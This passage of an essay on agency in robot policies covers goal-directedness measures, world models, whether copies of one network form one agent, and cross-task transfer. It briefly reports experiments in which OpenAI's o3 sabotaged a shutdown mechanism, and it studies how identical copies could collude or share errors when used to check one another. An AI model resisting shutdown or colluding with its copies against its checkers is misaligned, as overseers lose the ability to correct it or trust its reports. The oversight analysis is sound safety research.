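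A network can change its behaviour without changing its weights. π0.7 receives a few seconds of past images. If it used these images to detect that the arm was moving away from the mug, and then reversed its commands, it would be adapting within the episode. Whether this would make it an agent depends on how someone draws the causal model. Kenton and colleagues separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is, and they test for responses to changes in the mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) that one can draw the same system with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent in only one of the drawings.

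The method also counts agents, by grouping together decisions that serve the same utility. If someone models a policy that folds and pours, and includes its training process so that something adapts, they will find one agent if they draw one decision and one outcome ("the robot did what the prompt asked"), but two if they draw folding and pouring as separate decisions with separate outcomes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the choice of variables. They also show that the method plainly errs when a person and a robot share a utility function, because it merges them into a single agent.

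### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a score. Suppose someone thinks a system is pursuing a utility function U. For every level of success at U, the method finds the most random policy that reaches that level, so that it assumes nothing about the system except how good it is at U. It then asks how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actions than blind guessing does:

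MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π [ Σ ( log q(action | observation) − log 1/k ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Here q ranges over those most random policies, k is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all the system's decisions. A mouse that can see the cheese and always goes towards it scores log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be accidental.

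The score depends only on behaviour, so frozen weights make no difference to it. It matters much more what U can depend on. MacDermott and colleagues note that for a system that follows instructions, U has to depend on the instruction. For example, a robot might be told "left" or "right" equally often and always obey. Its score is 0 if U can depend only on where it ends up, because it ends up on each side equally often, but the full 0.69 if U can also depend on the instruction.

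Comparing the two scores gives a rough test for whether a goal comes from the prompt. The obedient robot scores highly for doing what the prompt says and zero for going to either side. A robot that heads for its charger under every prompt would score highly for reaching the charger, even if U ignored the prompt. The utility theorem could not provide such a test, though someone still has to think of the charger as a possible goal. The tester should also give each instruction equally often, because if 90% of the instructions were "left", the obedient robot would score 0.37 for going left, as if it had a preference of its own.

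MacDermott and colleagues also proved a result that bears on persistent goals. If a system can affect a later outcome only through certain earlier ones, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcomes as towards the later one. Suppose a robot can influence next week only through the state of the kitchen, its own position and its memory when the episode ends. A goal for next week would then leave some trace in those things, and a tester could look for it without waiting a week. The tester would still need to measure the right things, since the trace might be a single file.

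The method has only been shown to work on small problems. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. But when the method could choose U for itself, the score stayed in the thirties, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and looked as if it wanted only those. A robot that always leaves mugs in the same corner of the sink would similarly look as if it wanted them only there. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for "wanting" to perform exactly the actions it performs, so U must not depend on the actions. The score also covers only the tested situations, so a habit that serves one goal in the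 test kitchen may serve another elsewhere.

### What a capable policy must know about its world

None of these accounts shows what a policy has learned about its surroundings. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable policy must have learned a world model, which here means estimates of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state, takes a goal as input and doesn't act at random. Its goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between sequences, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer". For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about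 how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

The proof uses either-or goals to find out what the agent expects. Suppose a push makes a cup slide with probability 0.7, and the agent has to push it ten times, returning to the start after each push. It can succeed either by making the cup slide at most r times or by making it slide more than r times. An ideal agent pursues the more likely outcome. When r is 6, it pursues "more than 6", which has a probability of about 65%. When r is 7, it switches to "at most 7", which has a probability of about 62%. Someone who sees the switch at 7 can infer that the probability of sliding is roughly between 0.64 and 0.73. With a hundred pushes, the range narrows to about 0.69 to 0.70. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result produces a complete model of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

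Agents that make mistakes reveal less. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with probability 0.5, goals of 51 steps and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. The same limit holds for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if it can handle goals of 451 steps. The limit is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If a cup shatters once in a thousand pushes, the error with 51-step goals and δ = 0.1 could be as large as 0.007, seven times the probability. A fairly capable robot could therefore have almost no information about how likely the most important accident is.

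Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no world model if its goals concern only the result of its next action, because it can learn which action is best without learning how likely each result is. This exception depends on what the agent can achieve, not on how it learned, so the main theorem would still apply to a policy that learned by copying one action at a time if it could handle long sequences of subgoals.

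Real robots don't meet the assumptions exactly. Nobody can return a broken cup to its earlier state, a camera shows only part of a kitchen, and no current VLA comes close to succeeding at every sequence of fifty subgoals. The result seems to tolerate some failures. In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered an accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less orderly settings and shows that the agent needs to handle only goals made from two different subgoals. Looking for such models inside real VLAs requires testing their internals directly.

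The theorem is about shared knowledge because the transition function P(s′ | s, a) does not contain the goal g. A cup slides in the same way whether the task is to wash it or to throw it away, so what the policy learns about sliding applies to both. For the same reason, the theorem is no evidence of a shared goal. A robot designed to frustrate every request would need the same knowledge of cups. The proof also takes the goals as given. Richens and colleagues point out that any two of the environment, the goal and the policy are enough to work out the third. Their method uses the goal and the policy to work out the environment, so it can't also discover the goal.

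The theorem also does not show that the policy uses the same mechanism for different tasks. It extracts the model from the policy's choices under many goals, and those choices could come from a separate program for each goal. The collection would then contain the knowledge even though no single program did.

### Five cells in a row

A small example shows how two policies can behave identically but have different machinery. A robot moves along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Any cell can be the goal g, and the robot can start from any of the other four, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of starting cell and goal. In each pair, the correct move is the one that brings the robot closer to the goal.

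One program stores a separate table for each goal, with four entries saying which way to go from each other cell. Another uses a single rule for all the goals:

direction = c × sign(g − o)

Here o is the robot's current cell, the sign is +1 if the goal is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and c is a stored number that starts at +1. Both programs get all 20 pairs right. They compute the same function π(a | o, g), so every test based only on behaviour gives them the same result.

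Now an engineer reverses the motors, so that a command to go right moves the robot left. The engineer retrains both programs on only two of the five goals.

| | Separate tables | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the reversal | 20 | 20 |
| Correct just after the reversal | 0 | 0 |
| Correct after retraining on two goals | 8 | 20 |
| Goal when g is blank | None | None |

Retraining corrects the four entries in each of two tables and leaves the other 12 entries unchanged. The shared rule needs only one change, from c = +1 to c = −1, which also corrects the three goals that the engineer never mentioned. This difference in the machinery is real, and it appears only when someone changes the programs. Just after the reversal, both programs still got the same score for goal-directedness because they moved away from the goal as reliably as they had once moved towards it.

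A neural network would probably correct between 8 and 20 pairs, but even 20 would not show that the tasks share a decision process. Suppose the five tables all send their commands through one output stage, which converts "left" and "right" into motor currents. Retraining could reverse that stage and correct all 20 pairs, even though the decisions would still come from five separate tables. The result also depends on the training method, which might store exceptions for the two practised goals and never change c. Improvement on unpractised tasks therefore shows that the tasks share something, but that could be just the wiring to the motors.

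Neither program has a goal when g is blank. The first has no table to consult, and the second can't calculate g − o. An engineer could add the line "if g is blank, go to cell 3" to either program, which would give it a goal that didn't come from a prompt. With a different line, "if g is blank, use the last g", and a place to store that number between episodes, it would have a persistent goal. Both additions would work equally well with five tables or one rule.

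## Whether one set of weights makes one agent

Suppose the engineer adds the line that sends the robot to cell 3 whenever g is blank, then installs the program on a hundred robots, each in its own row. All hundred now have a goal that did not come from a prompt. But each one goes to cell 3 of its own row and does not help a robot stuck in the next row. We could call this one agent with a hundred bodies, or a hundred identical agents. The same question arises for neural networks, because many robots can run one file of weights. The answer affects whether a client can rely on one copy to check another.

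### Four candidates

"The agent" could mean the weights, a running instance or the whole system. Work on chatbots adds a fourth candidate, the role that a prompt sets up. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI character, cites a list of six candidates that also includes the collective of all running copies and the lineage of successive versions. The table covers the four that matter most for robots.

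| Candidate | What would count as its goal | When it begins | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | A tendency that every copy shows under every prompt | When training finishes | When someone deletes the last copy of the file |
| A running instance | Whatever this copy is steering towards now | When a computer loads the weights | When the program stops |
| The role | What the prompt asks for | With the prompt | When the episode ends or the prompt changes |
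| The whole system | The objective in its planner or memory, such as a job list | When someone assembles it and switches it on | When someone dismantles it or wipes its memory |

A robot wiping a counter on a Tuesday afternoon might run on weights that are eight months old and also in use in four hundred other kitchens. The instance started at eight that morning, the role began two minutes ago with the words "wipe the counter", and the system has been working through a list since Monday. If the robot breaks a glass, the agent that broke it could be the weights, the instance, the role or the system.

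The weights are an odd candidate for a single agent, because a file does nothing until a computer runs it. *How to Count AIs* borrows a test from John Locke, on which mental states belong to the same thinker if they tend to interact with one another and not with anyone else's. By this test, two robots running the same weights in different warehouses are not one thinker, because what one sees has no effect on what the other does. The weights still matter, because they store any tendencies left by training, and every copy shares them.

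### What a chatbot user is talking to

Chalmers holds that the users of a language model are talking to a "quasi-agent". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition, on which a system has a quasi-belief or quasi-desire if an observer can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief or desire, whether or not it has a mind. Chalmers accepts that this standard is easy to meet, and that a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-desires to cover the apartment. A policy that puts a mug in the sink easily meets it too. It is harder to say which thing has the quasi-desire, and Chalmers works through the candidates by elimination.

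The best candidate for what a user is talking to is the thread, a series of instances linked by memory. One instance succeeds another if it receives the other's whole conversation, including the latest input and output, as its context. The model is a poor candidate because it is only a set of numbers. A particular machine is too, because a company serves many chats on the same machines and moves each chat between them. A "virtual instance", meaning one running copy spread over several machines, is closer, but the company can switch to a different model in the middle of a conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner.

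This definition gives strange results for robots. RT-2 received none of its earlier images or outputs, so by the definition no round was a successor to the one before it, and dozens of separate threads moved the can of Coca-Cola across the counter. Gato and π0.7 fit the definition better because each step's input overlaps with the previous step's, but a late step's input may contain nothing from the beginning.

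A chain like this might be enough for identity, since people forget most of their childhood too, but it does little to maintain a robot's goal. If someone deleted π0.7's past frames while it was moving a mug, it could probably finish the job, because the scene and the repeated instruction provide most of the continuity, as they did for RT-2. A chatbot that lost its history halfway through a conversation would lose the subject. Memory matters more to a robot when the scene doesn't show what has already happened, such as whether it has salted the soup.

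The objection to identifying the agent with a machine is weaker for robots. If a robot carries its own computer and does one job at a time, there is one instance running on one machine in one body. The running instance is then a more natural candidate for the agent than it is with a chatbot, though it still retains almost nothing from one episode to the next.

Congdon objects that even a thread may not belong to a single model. Someone could alternate between two language models, one token at a time, and Congdon expects that the text would still make sense. A robot could similarly switch between two competent policies every half second. If both were heading for the mug by similar routes, the robot would probably still get it to the sink. The task and the state of the kitchen would carry over from one policy to the other, which suggests that the role is a better candidate for the agent than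 the network is.

### The role a prompt sets up

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a simulator that can play any number of characters. Their account concerns base models, which are trained to predict text but not to behave as assistants. On this view, the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own, though a character can appear to have all three as long as the model plays it convincingly.

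They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who picks an object at the start keeps it in mind throughout. A language model that "picks" an object produces answers consistent with its earlier ones without committing to any object. If the user gives up, reads the solution and asks the model to regenerate that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits every answer.

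Something similar could happen when someone asks a robot for a mug and there are three identical ones on the table. π0.7 produces its movements by refining random noise, so if someone reset the scene and ran the episode again, the arm might go to a different mug. Before the arm moved, there may have been no particular mug it was going to fetch. Once the gripper is above one mug, its position makes the robot more likely to pick that one.

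Robots and chatbots differ in the roles they can learn. A language model is trained on novels and screenplays, so a prompt can make it play a jealous lover or a murderous computer. The closest equivalent in π0.7's movements is the choice between clumsy and skilled performance. The distinction between playing a role and really doing something is also weaker for robots, because a robot that moves a cup as part of a role still moves the cup. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction starts to look moot for chatbots too when they can send emails.

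If a hundred people ask a hundred copies to wipe the counter, the copies may be playing one role or a hundred. *This Is So Claude!* discusses two views of chatbot personas that answer this differently. The instance-persona view counts each stretch of a persona in one running copy as a separate candidate for a mind. The model-persona view groups all the stretches of the same persona across copies of the same model. A character might instead belong to the conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) compares chatting with a language model to a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which the players create the characters together, and allows a character to continue across several instances of the model. This view fits robots poorly, because the person who wants the counter wiped usually contributes only one sentence.

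A role closely fits Drexler's idea of a service, since it exists to do one job and ends when the job is done. But that doesn't settle whether the copies of a model filling a hundred roles together form one larger agent.

### Copies that choose alike

The best argument that one set of weights makes one agent is about choices, not memories. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who are in separate rooms and can't communicate.

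| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | Both get $1,000,000 | Agent gets $0, twin gets $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent gets $1,001,000, twin gets $0 | Both get $1,000 |

According to causal decision theory, the agent should consider only what her own action causes. Whatever her twin does, defecting earns her an extra $1,000, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should instead treat her choice as the output of a function that both of them compute. Both will then make the same choice, and she prefers $1,000,000 to $1,000, so she cooperates. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums up their theory as advice to choose how all instances of your decision function will behave.

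They compare this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one add 6,288 and 1,048 and display 7,336 can be almost certain what the other would display for the same sum, because both compute the same function, even though neither affects the other. Copies of a robot policy are related in the same way. Given the same prompt, images and random numbers, they produce the same movement, apart from small hardware errors. Anyone who wants to predict or correct the robots should therefore treat the weights as the unit.

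This is a good reason to test and repair the weights as one thing, but it doesn't show that the copies want the same outcome. Calculators agree perfectly without sharing a goal. The twins don't share one either, since the agent cooperates because she would be personally better off. Two followers of causal decision theory are just as closely correlated, and both defect. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) adds that a follower of functional decision theory stops cooperating when the other player doesn't share her decision function, which would be hard to explain if she cooperated out of concern for the other player.

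A small change to the story separates correlation from a common aim. Suppose only one twin has a choice, and both have always known which one. She can pay $1 to give her twin $1,000,000. Her twin has no decision to make, so there is no other choice for hers to correlate with. She would keep the dollar if she cared only about her own money, but pay it if the two pooled their money.

Correlated choices can even interfere with a common aim. Suppose two robots with the same weights meet on either side of a narrow doorway, and their views are mirror images. A single agent with two bodies would send one through first. Two copies that always choose alike will both wait or both go. If each instead goes with probability p, using its own random numbers, the chance that exactly one goes is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. Shared training might have given them a rule, such as waiting if the hinge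 is on the left. The copies could then coordinate without exchanging a signal, which unrelated policies might not be able to do. But drivers who keep to the right also coordinate by a shared rule, and they are separate agents with their own destinations.

Copies with the same goal in their weights can still compete with each other. If a hundred copies of the robot that heads for its charger under every prompt were in a building with only one charger, each would try to get its own place there.

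*How to Count AIs* calls goals of this kind indexical, meaning they are achieved only if this particular agent achieves them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it. The paper proposes that the law count AI agents by their goals, and gives the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so they are two agents. If each is equally happy when either succeeds, they will cover for each other, and the law has to treat them as one. By this standard, copies of a robot policy count as separate agents, if they are agents at all, because "Put the mug in the sink" refers to the mug in front of a particular copy's camera. Another copy clearing a different kitchen doesn't fulfill that instruction.

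*How to Count AIs* cites some evidence from language models of concern for copies. In early experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt added that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, resistance increased in the models that had already shown it. *How to Count AIs* reads this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to copies. That may be right, but the added sentence also resembles dialogue from films about an AI fighting for its life, so on the role-play account it could have prompted the models to play that character. A comparable test for robots would be to put two copies beside one charger and see whether the one with the fuller battery gives way, although a learned rule of courtesy could also produce that result.

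### Whether copies can check each other

The copies could therefore be separate agents, or not agents at all, and still be poor checks on one another. Drexler's point that a client can consult one service or its competitor partly holds for two copies, since the client can send them different messages. But a client who asks a competitor for a second opinion hopes that the competitor will make different mistakes.

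In Section 20 of the 2019 report, Drexler explains why the second opinion matters. Even if very capable question-answering systems might try to deceive their users, a client could get trustworthy answers by having several systems propose solutions and others criticise them, as long as they don't collude. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that make repeated decisions in view of one another, particularly if it can succeed without all of them taking part. It is harder among many systems with different histories and opposing objectives, where a single honest critic can expose the rest.

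Frozen policies meet some of these conditions easily. A fresh copy with no memory makes a single decision, so it can't build an understanding with a partner over many rounds. But copies do as badly as possible on similarity, because they are identical. Adding more copies as critics doesn't help much, because a hundred copies that judge alike will all be honest or all be dishonest. Drexler also points out that fixed functions can't negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose, but the twins in separate rooms didn't need to negotiate.

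In a footnote in the same section, Drexler considers systems that infer the existence of others like themselves and follow a decision theory that leads them to collude. He answers that systems this capable would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including some acting as judges and competitors, and would see that deception was too risky. This answer depends on those other systems existing, so the inference would be false if one network filled every role.

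Robot policies can make the same mistakes without sharing an aim, even though current ones are far from deliberately working against their critics. Suppose a robot sorts dishes into glass and plastic, a second network sorts the same dishes from the same images, and a person steps in whenever they disagree. Each network is right 90% of the time. A mistake goes unnoticed only when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the dishes. If they always make the same errors, the second network catches none of them, and mistakes on 10% of the dishes go unnoticed.

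A measure called error consistency covers the cases in between:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here "agreement" means that both networks are right or both are wrong. Two independent networks would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The share of unnoticed mistakes is 0.01 + 0.09k, which is 1% at k = 0 and 5.5% at k = 0.5. A checker that looks half independent therefore misses 5.5 times as many mistakes as a fully independent one.

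Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure for multiple-choice questions. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which makes sense for checking because a client would notice the difference. In CAPA, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it gives the options. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. Even two exact copies score below 1 if they are unsure, because their sampled answers will sometimes differ.

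They first tested whether language models grade similar models more leniently. Nine language models released in 2024 judged 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list of options and once in its own words. The researchers used the first set of answers to calculate how similar the models were and gave the second set to the judges, which marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the solution.

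The judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects ability, since a good judge will resemble other good models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. For example, the larger Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen2.5 model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama 51%.

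Similarity also reduces what one model can learn from another. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy started at 75.1%, 4.1 points below their teachers', and rose by 7.4 points, ending above their teachers'. The gains were smaller where student and teacher had made similar mistakes before training (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). A robot maker who used one copy of a policy to correct another's training data would have an extreme form of the same problem.

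Using a competitor's model may help less than Drexler hoped. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Policies from different robot makers would start out even more alike if they were built on the same backbone.

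These results are correlations, and they come from multiple-choice questions. Testing causation would require making a model less similar to others without also making it worse, and nobody had a way to do that yet. Robots are also well suited to checking, because it is often easier to see whether a job is done than to do it. If a mug slips out of the gripper, a second copy of the same network, viewing the floor through another camera, may well detect it. But if the network mistakes a glass bowl for a plastic one, the copy is much less likely to help, since it will probably make the same mistake from any angle.

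Drexler's 2023 revision suggested that developers can diversify a language model through further training or different prompts. A robot maker can test whether this produces an independent checker by giving the policy and the checker the same recorded scenes and counting how often both are wrong on the same scene. If a new prompt doesn't change that count, the client has a second service whose judgment isn't independent of the first.

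## Experiments on learning across tasks

If folding and pouring use the same parts of a network, training it to fold should change how it pours. Researchers can test for this without looking inside the network. Let J_j be how well a policy does task j on average. The effect on task j of training on task i is then

Δ(i → j) = J_j after training on i − J_j before

A positive Δ indicates transfer, and a negative Δ indicates interference. In the row of five cells, retraining the shared rule on two goals also corrected the other three, so Δ was positive. With separate tables, Δ was zero.

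If training on one task makes a robot worse at others, that can show the tasks share a mechanism as clearly as improvement would. Suppose the motors work normally and an engineer trains the robot to move away from cell 5 whenever cell 5 is the goal. With separate tables, this makes the four entries for that goal wrong and leaves the other 16 correct. With the shared rule, c changes from +1 to −1, and the robot goes the wrong way for every goal.

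Researchers often estimate Δ by training one network with the data for task i and another without it, then comparing them on task j.

### Gato's held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues ran an early version of this test. They left four tasks out of the training data: swinging up a pole on a moving cart, an assembly job for the simulated arm in Meta-World, gathering apples in a simulated 3D world called DM Lab, and the Atari game Boxing. They then prepared smaller, 364-million-parameter versions of Gato in four ways. One network trained on all the remaining data, one only on tasks from the same family as the new task, and one only on text and images, while the fourth had no prior training. They then fine-tuned each network on a limited number of demonstrations of the new task.

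| New task | Did adding data from other families help? | Did text and images alone help? |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Yes | No |
| Assembly | Yes, slightly | No, they made learning worse |
| Gathering apples | No | Yes |
| Boxing | No, and the untrained network seemed to do best | No |

The cart and assembly tasks may have benefited from knowledge of how movements unfold, or just from familiarity with long sequences of joint readings and torques. They could not have benefited from an ability to recognise objects, because neither task uses images. The apple task could not show much benefit from broader data, because data from the same family already brought the score close to the maximum of 19. Reed and colleagues suggest that text and images helped with the apple task because DM Lab's scenes look fairly natural, and that nothing helped with Boxing because its screen looks so unlike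 the other data.

Transfer was much larger on the real robot arm. After fine-tuning on the 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to record, Gato succeeded in 60% of its attempts. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in 1 of 200, or 0.5%. It consistently moved towards the blue block and sometimes got it onto the green one, but it almost never produced a stable stack. Gato had already learned to stack from more than 15,000 recordings of the same arm putting red on blue, so this result doesn't show that training on Atari or web pages helped.

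Gato played Atari games worse than a specialist network of the same size. Reed and colleagues trained the specialist on nothing but 51 Atari games, and it beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. The specialist fell short on the other seven, but the programs that supplied its training data were also worse than the average human at those games, so it did about as well as its data allowed. Gato spent only about a tenth of its training on the 51 games, so it may have lacked practice or capacity, and the comparison can't show whether learning other tasks interfered with its play. Reed and colleagues expected a larger network to narrow the gap, but they had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

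### Skills from other robots

A year later, in *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), researchers from 21 institutions tested whether one robot could learn from another's experience. They pooled 60 datasets containing more than a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot. For the experiments, they used data from nine robot arms and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. They did little to correct for differences between the robots, so the same output numbers could produce quite different motions on different arms, and the network had to adjust its commands to the robot it was controlling.

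The most informative trials tested a Google robot on tasks that were absent from its own training data but present in Bridge, a dataset recorded on a different arm, the WidowX. RT-2, trained only on the Google robot's data and web data, succeeded in 27.3% of these trials. RT-2-X, which added the other robots' data, succeeded in 75.8%. Retraining RT-2-X without Bridge lowered its success rate to 42.8%. Bridge therefore accounted for 33 points of the 48.5-point gain, or about two-thirds. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison because it traces most of the gain to a particular source.

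Web data also helped. A smaller, 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2-X scored 48.7% on the same tasks when it started from a vision-language model and 0% when it started from scratch. But the other robots' data did not improve results on tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X scored 61%.

Physical Intelligence later measured what different kinds of data contribute to a VLA. Its *π0.5* (2025), which announced a predecessor of π0.7, gives results for versions trained without one part of the data. In each trial, the robot had to move one of five objects in an unfamiliar kitchen to a drawer or sink. The target was always further away than the others, so a policy that couldn't interpret the instruction should have picked it only about 20% of the time.

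| Training data | Familiar kinds of object: chosen / put in place | Unfamiliar kinds of object: chosen / put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% / 83% | 94% / 94% |
| No web data | 86% / 82% | 80% / 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74% / 67% | 67% / 49% |
| No data from stationary robots in many homes | 66% / 57% | 33% / 31% |

The full model did better with unfamiliar objects, such as a funnel and safety goggles, than with familiar ones, so the two sets were probably not equally hard, and comparisons within a column are safer. Removing web data made almost no difference with familiar objects but lowered success with unfamiliar ones by 20 points. Removing either kind of robot data hurt performance in every column. The accompanying paper, *π0.5* (2025), reports a similar pattern in longer jobs, such as making a bed. Removing either kind of robot data significantly lowered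 performance, while removing web data did not. Each policy had 10 trials on each of four tasks.

The same paper contains a less obvious case of transfer, from words to movements. Learning to name the next step improved the robot's movements even when it didn't name the step before moving. π0.5 normally writes its next step, such as "pick up the pillow", before it moves. The researchers switched this off at run time but kept the examples of written steps in the training data. Of the versions they tested, this one came second only to the full model. A version trained without such examples did significantly worse.

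Removing a source of data also shrinks the training set, which could explain part of these losses. Ai and colleagues controlled for this by training two versions of π0.7, one without the 20% of the robot data that covered the greatest variety of tasks and one without a random 20%. The version without the varied data did much worse on short tasks that neither version had been trained on, so the variety of tasks contributed something that more episodes of the same few tasks would not have.

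### A blinded comparison

Most of these results come from teams testing their own models, often with ten or so trials per task. The Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) took more precautions in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks recorded in-house, and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task. It ran 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and usually 200 per combination in simulation. The people judging the real trials did not know which policy was running. They tested every policy in random order from each starting arrangement, using an overlaid picture to put the objects back in the same places.

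On tasks from its training data, the broadly trained policy on its own did about as well as the single-task policies in simulation and worse on real robots under ordinary conditions. The team later found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have lowered these scores.

Fine-tuning the broad policy on one task at a time worked better. Across all tasks combined, the fine-tuned versions beat the single-task policies both in simulation and on real robots. On individual simulated tasks, the advantage was often too small to detect. The fine-tuned version was clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks under ordinary conditions, and on 10 of 16 when conditions were changed from those in the training data. Much of the benefit of training on other tasks was a better ability to handle unfamiliar conditions.

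Broad training also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for new tasks. When setting a breakfast table, a broad policy fine-tuned on 15% of the available demonstrations completed more of the task than a single-task policy trained on all of them, which never finished it. In simulation, the broad policy matched single-task policies on five long tasks with less than 30% of the data. When there was little data for the new task, adding more tasks to the earlier training steadily improved performance.

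These are some of the best-controlled results on transfer in robots, though each score comes from one trained network, and another training run might have turned out differently. They also complicate the idea of a single generalist, because the best performers were separate copies of one model, each fine-tuned for a different task. This is closer to Barnett's prediction of many specialised systems descending from a few base models than to one policy doing everything.

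π0.7 comes closer to a single policy doing everything. Ai and colleagues compared it with specialists that Physical Intelligence had trained separately, by trial and error, to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes. The one network performed about as well as each specialist, and on box building and the harder laundry it completed more jobs per hour. It had learned partly from recordings of those specialists and of other earlier models. When Ai and colleagues left such recordings out of its training, it did worse on all these tasks. The generalist had therefore overcome the kind of disadvantage that Gato had in Atari, but it still depended on specialists for some of its skill.

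### Folding a shirt with an unfamiliar arm

Ai and colleagues also tested whether π0.7 could fold laundry on a robot for which they had collected no folding data. Most of the folding demonstrations came from a small robot with two light arms. The test robot had two UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier and stood at the sides of the table instead of along one edge.

π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold a T-shirt laid flat on a table, which required three folds and a neat finish. Ten experienced operators tried the same task by remote control, with three attempts each and no practice, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had an average of 375 hours of experience with the company's robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. Their success rate doesn't match a whole number of successes out of 30, so the actual number of attempts was probably slightly different.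 With about 30 attempts, chance alone could shift such a rate by some 14 points in either direction, so the result supports only the conclusion that π0.7 was roughly as good as skilled people on their first attempts.

π0.7 did more than repeat the movements in its training data. Operators of the small robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the large arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the arms' shape better. In a simpler task, bagging shirts, operators had used one of the small robot's arms to hold a grocery bag open and the other to put the shirts in. π0.7 used a single large arm to lower the shirts in from above.

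But π0.7 had help folding the shirt. In the version compared with the operators, a separate image generator with 14 billion parameters supplied images for its prompt. These images improved performance significantly, and Ai and colleagues think they helped by showing what a reasonable grasp would look like on the new arms. Some of the transfer from one robot to another may therefore have happened in the image generator.

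In other tests, people supplied part of the skill. Physical Intelligence collected no demonstrations of π0.7's kitchen-appliance tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. A person coached the robot through them with instructions like "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues say that asking for the whole job at once would not have worked, since it takes up to five minutes and has several stages. π0.7 transferred skills like grasping and opening to an unfamiliar appliance, while the coach decided their order. When a planner trained on the coach's instructions replaced the coach, the robot did the job about as well, with no new demonstrations of movement.

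π0.7 generally succeeded between 60% and 80% of the time on tasks or robots that were new to it, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones. With so much training data, it is also uncertain whether a task is really new. The data may include a robot opening something very like an air fryer while doing another job, under a label that nobody would think to search for. Ai and colleagues accept this, and argue that generalising to new tasks consists of recombining fragments of experience like this.

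### Learning from one demonstration

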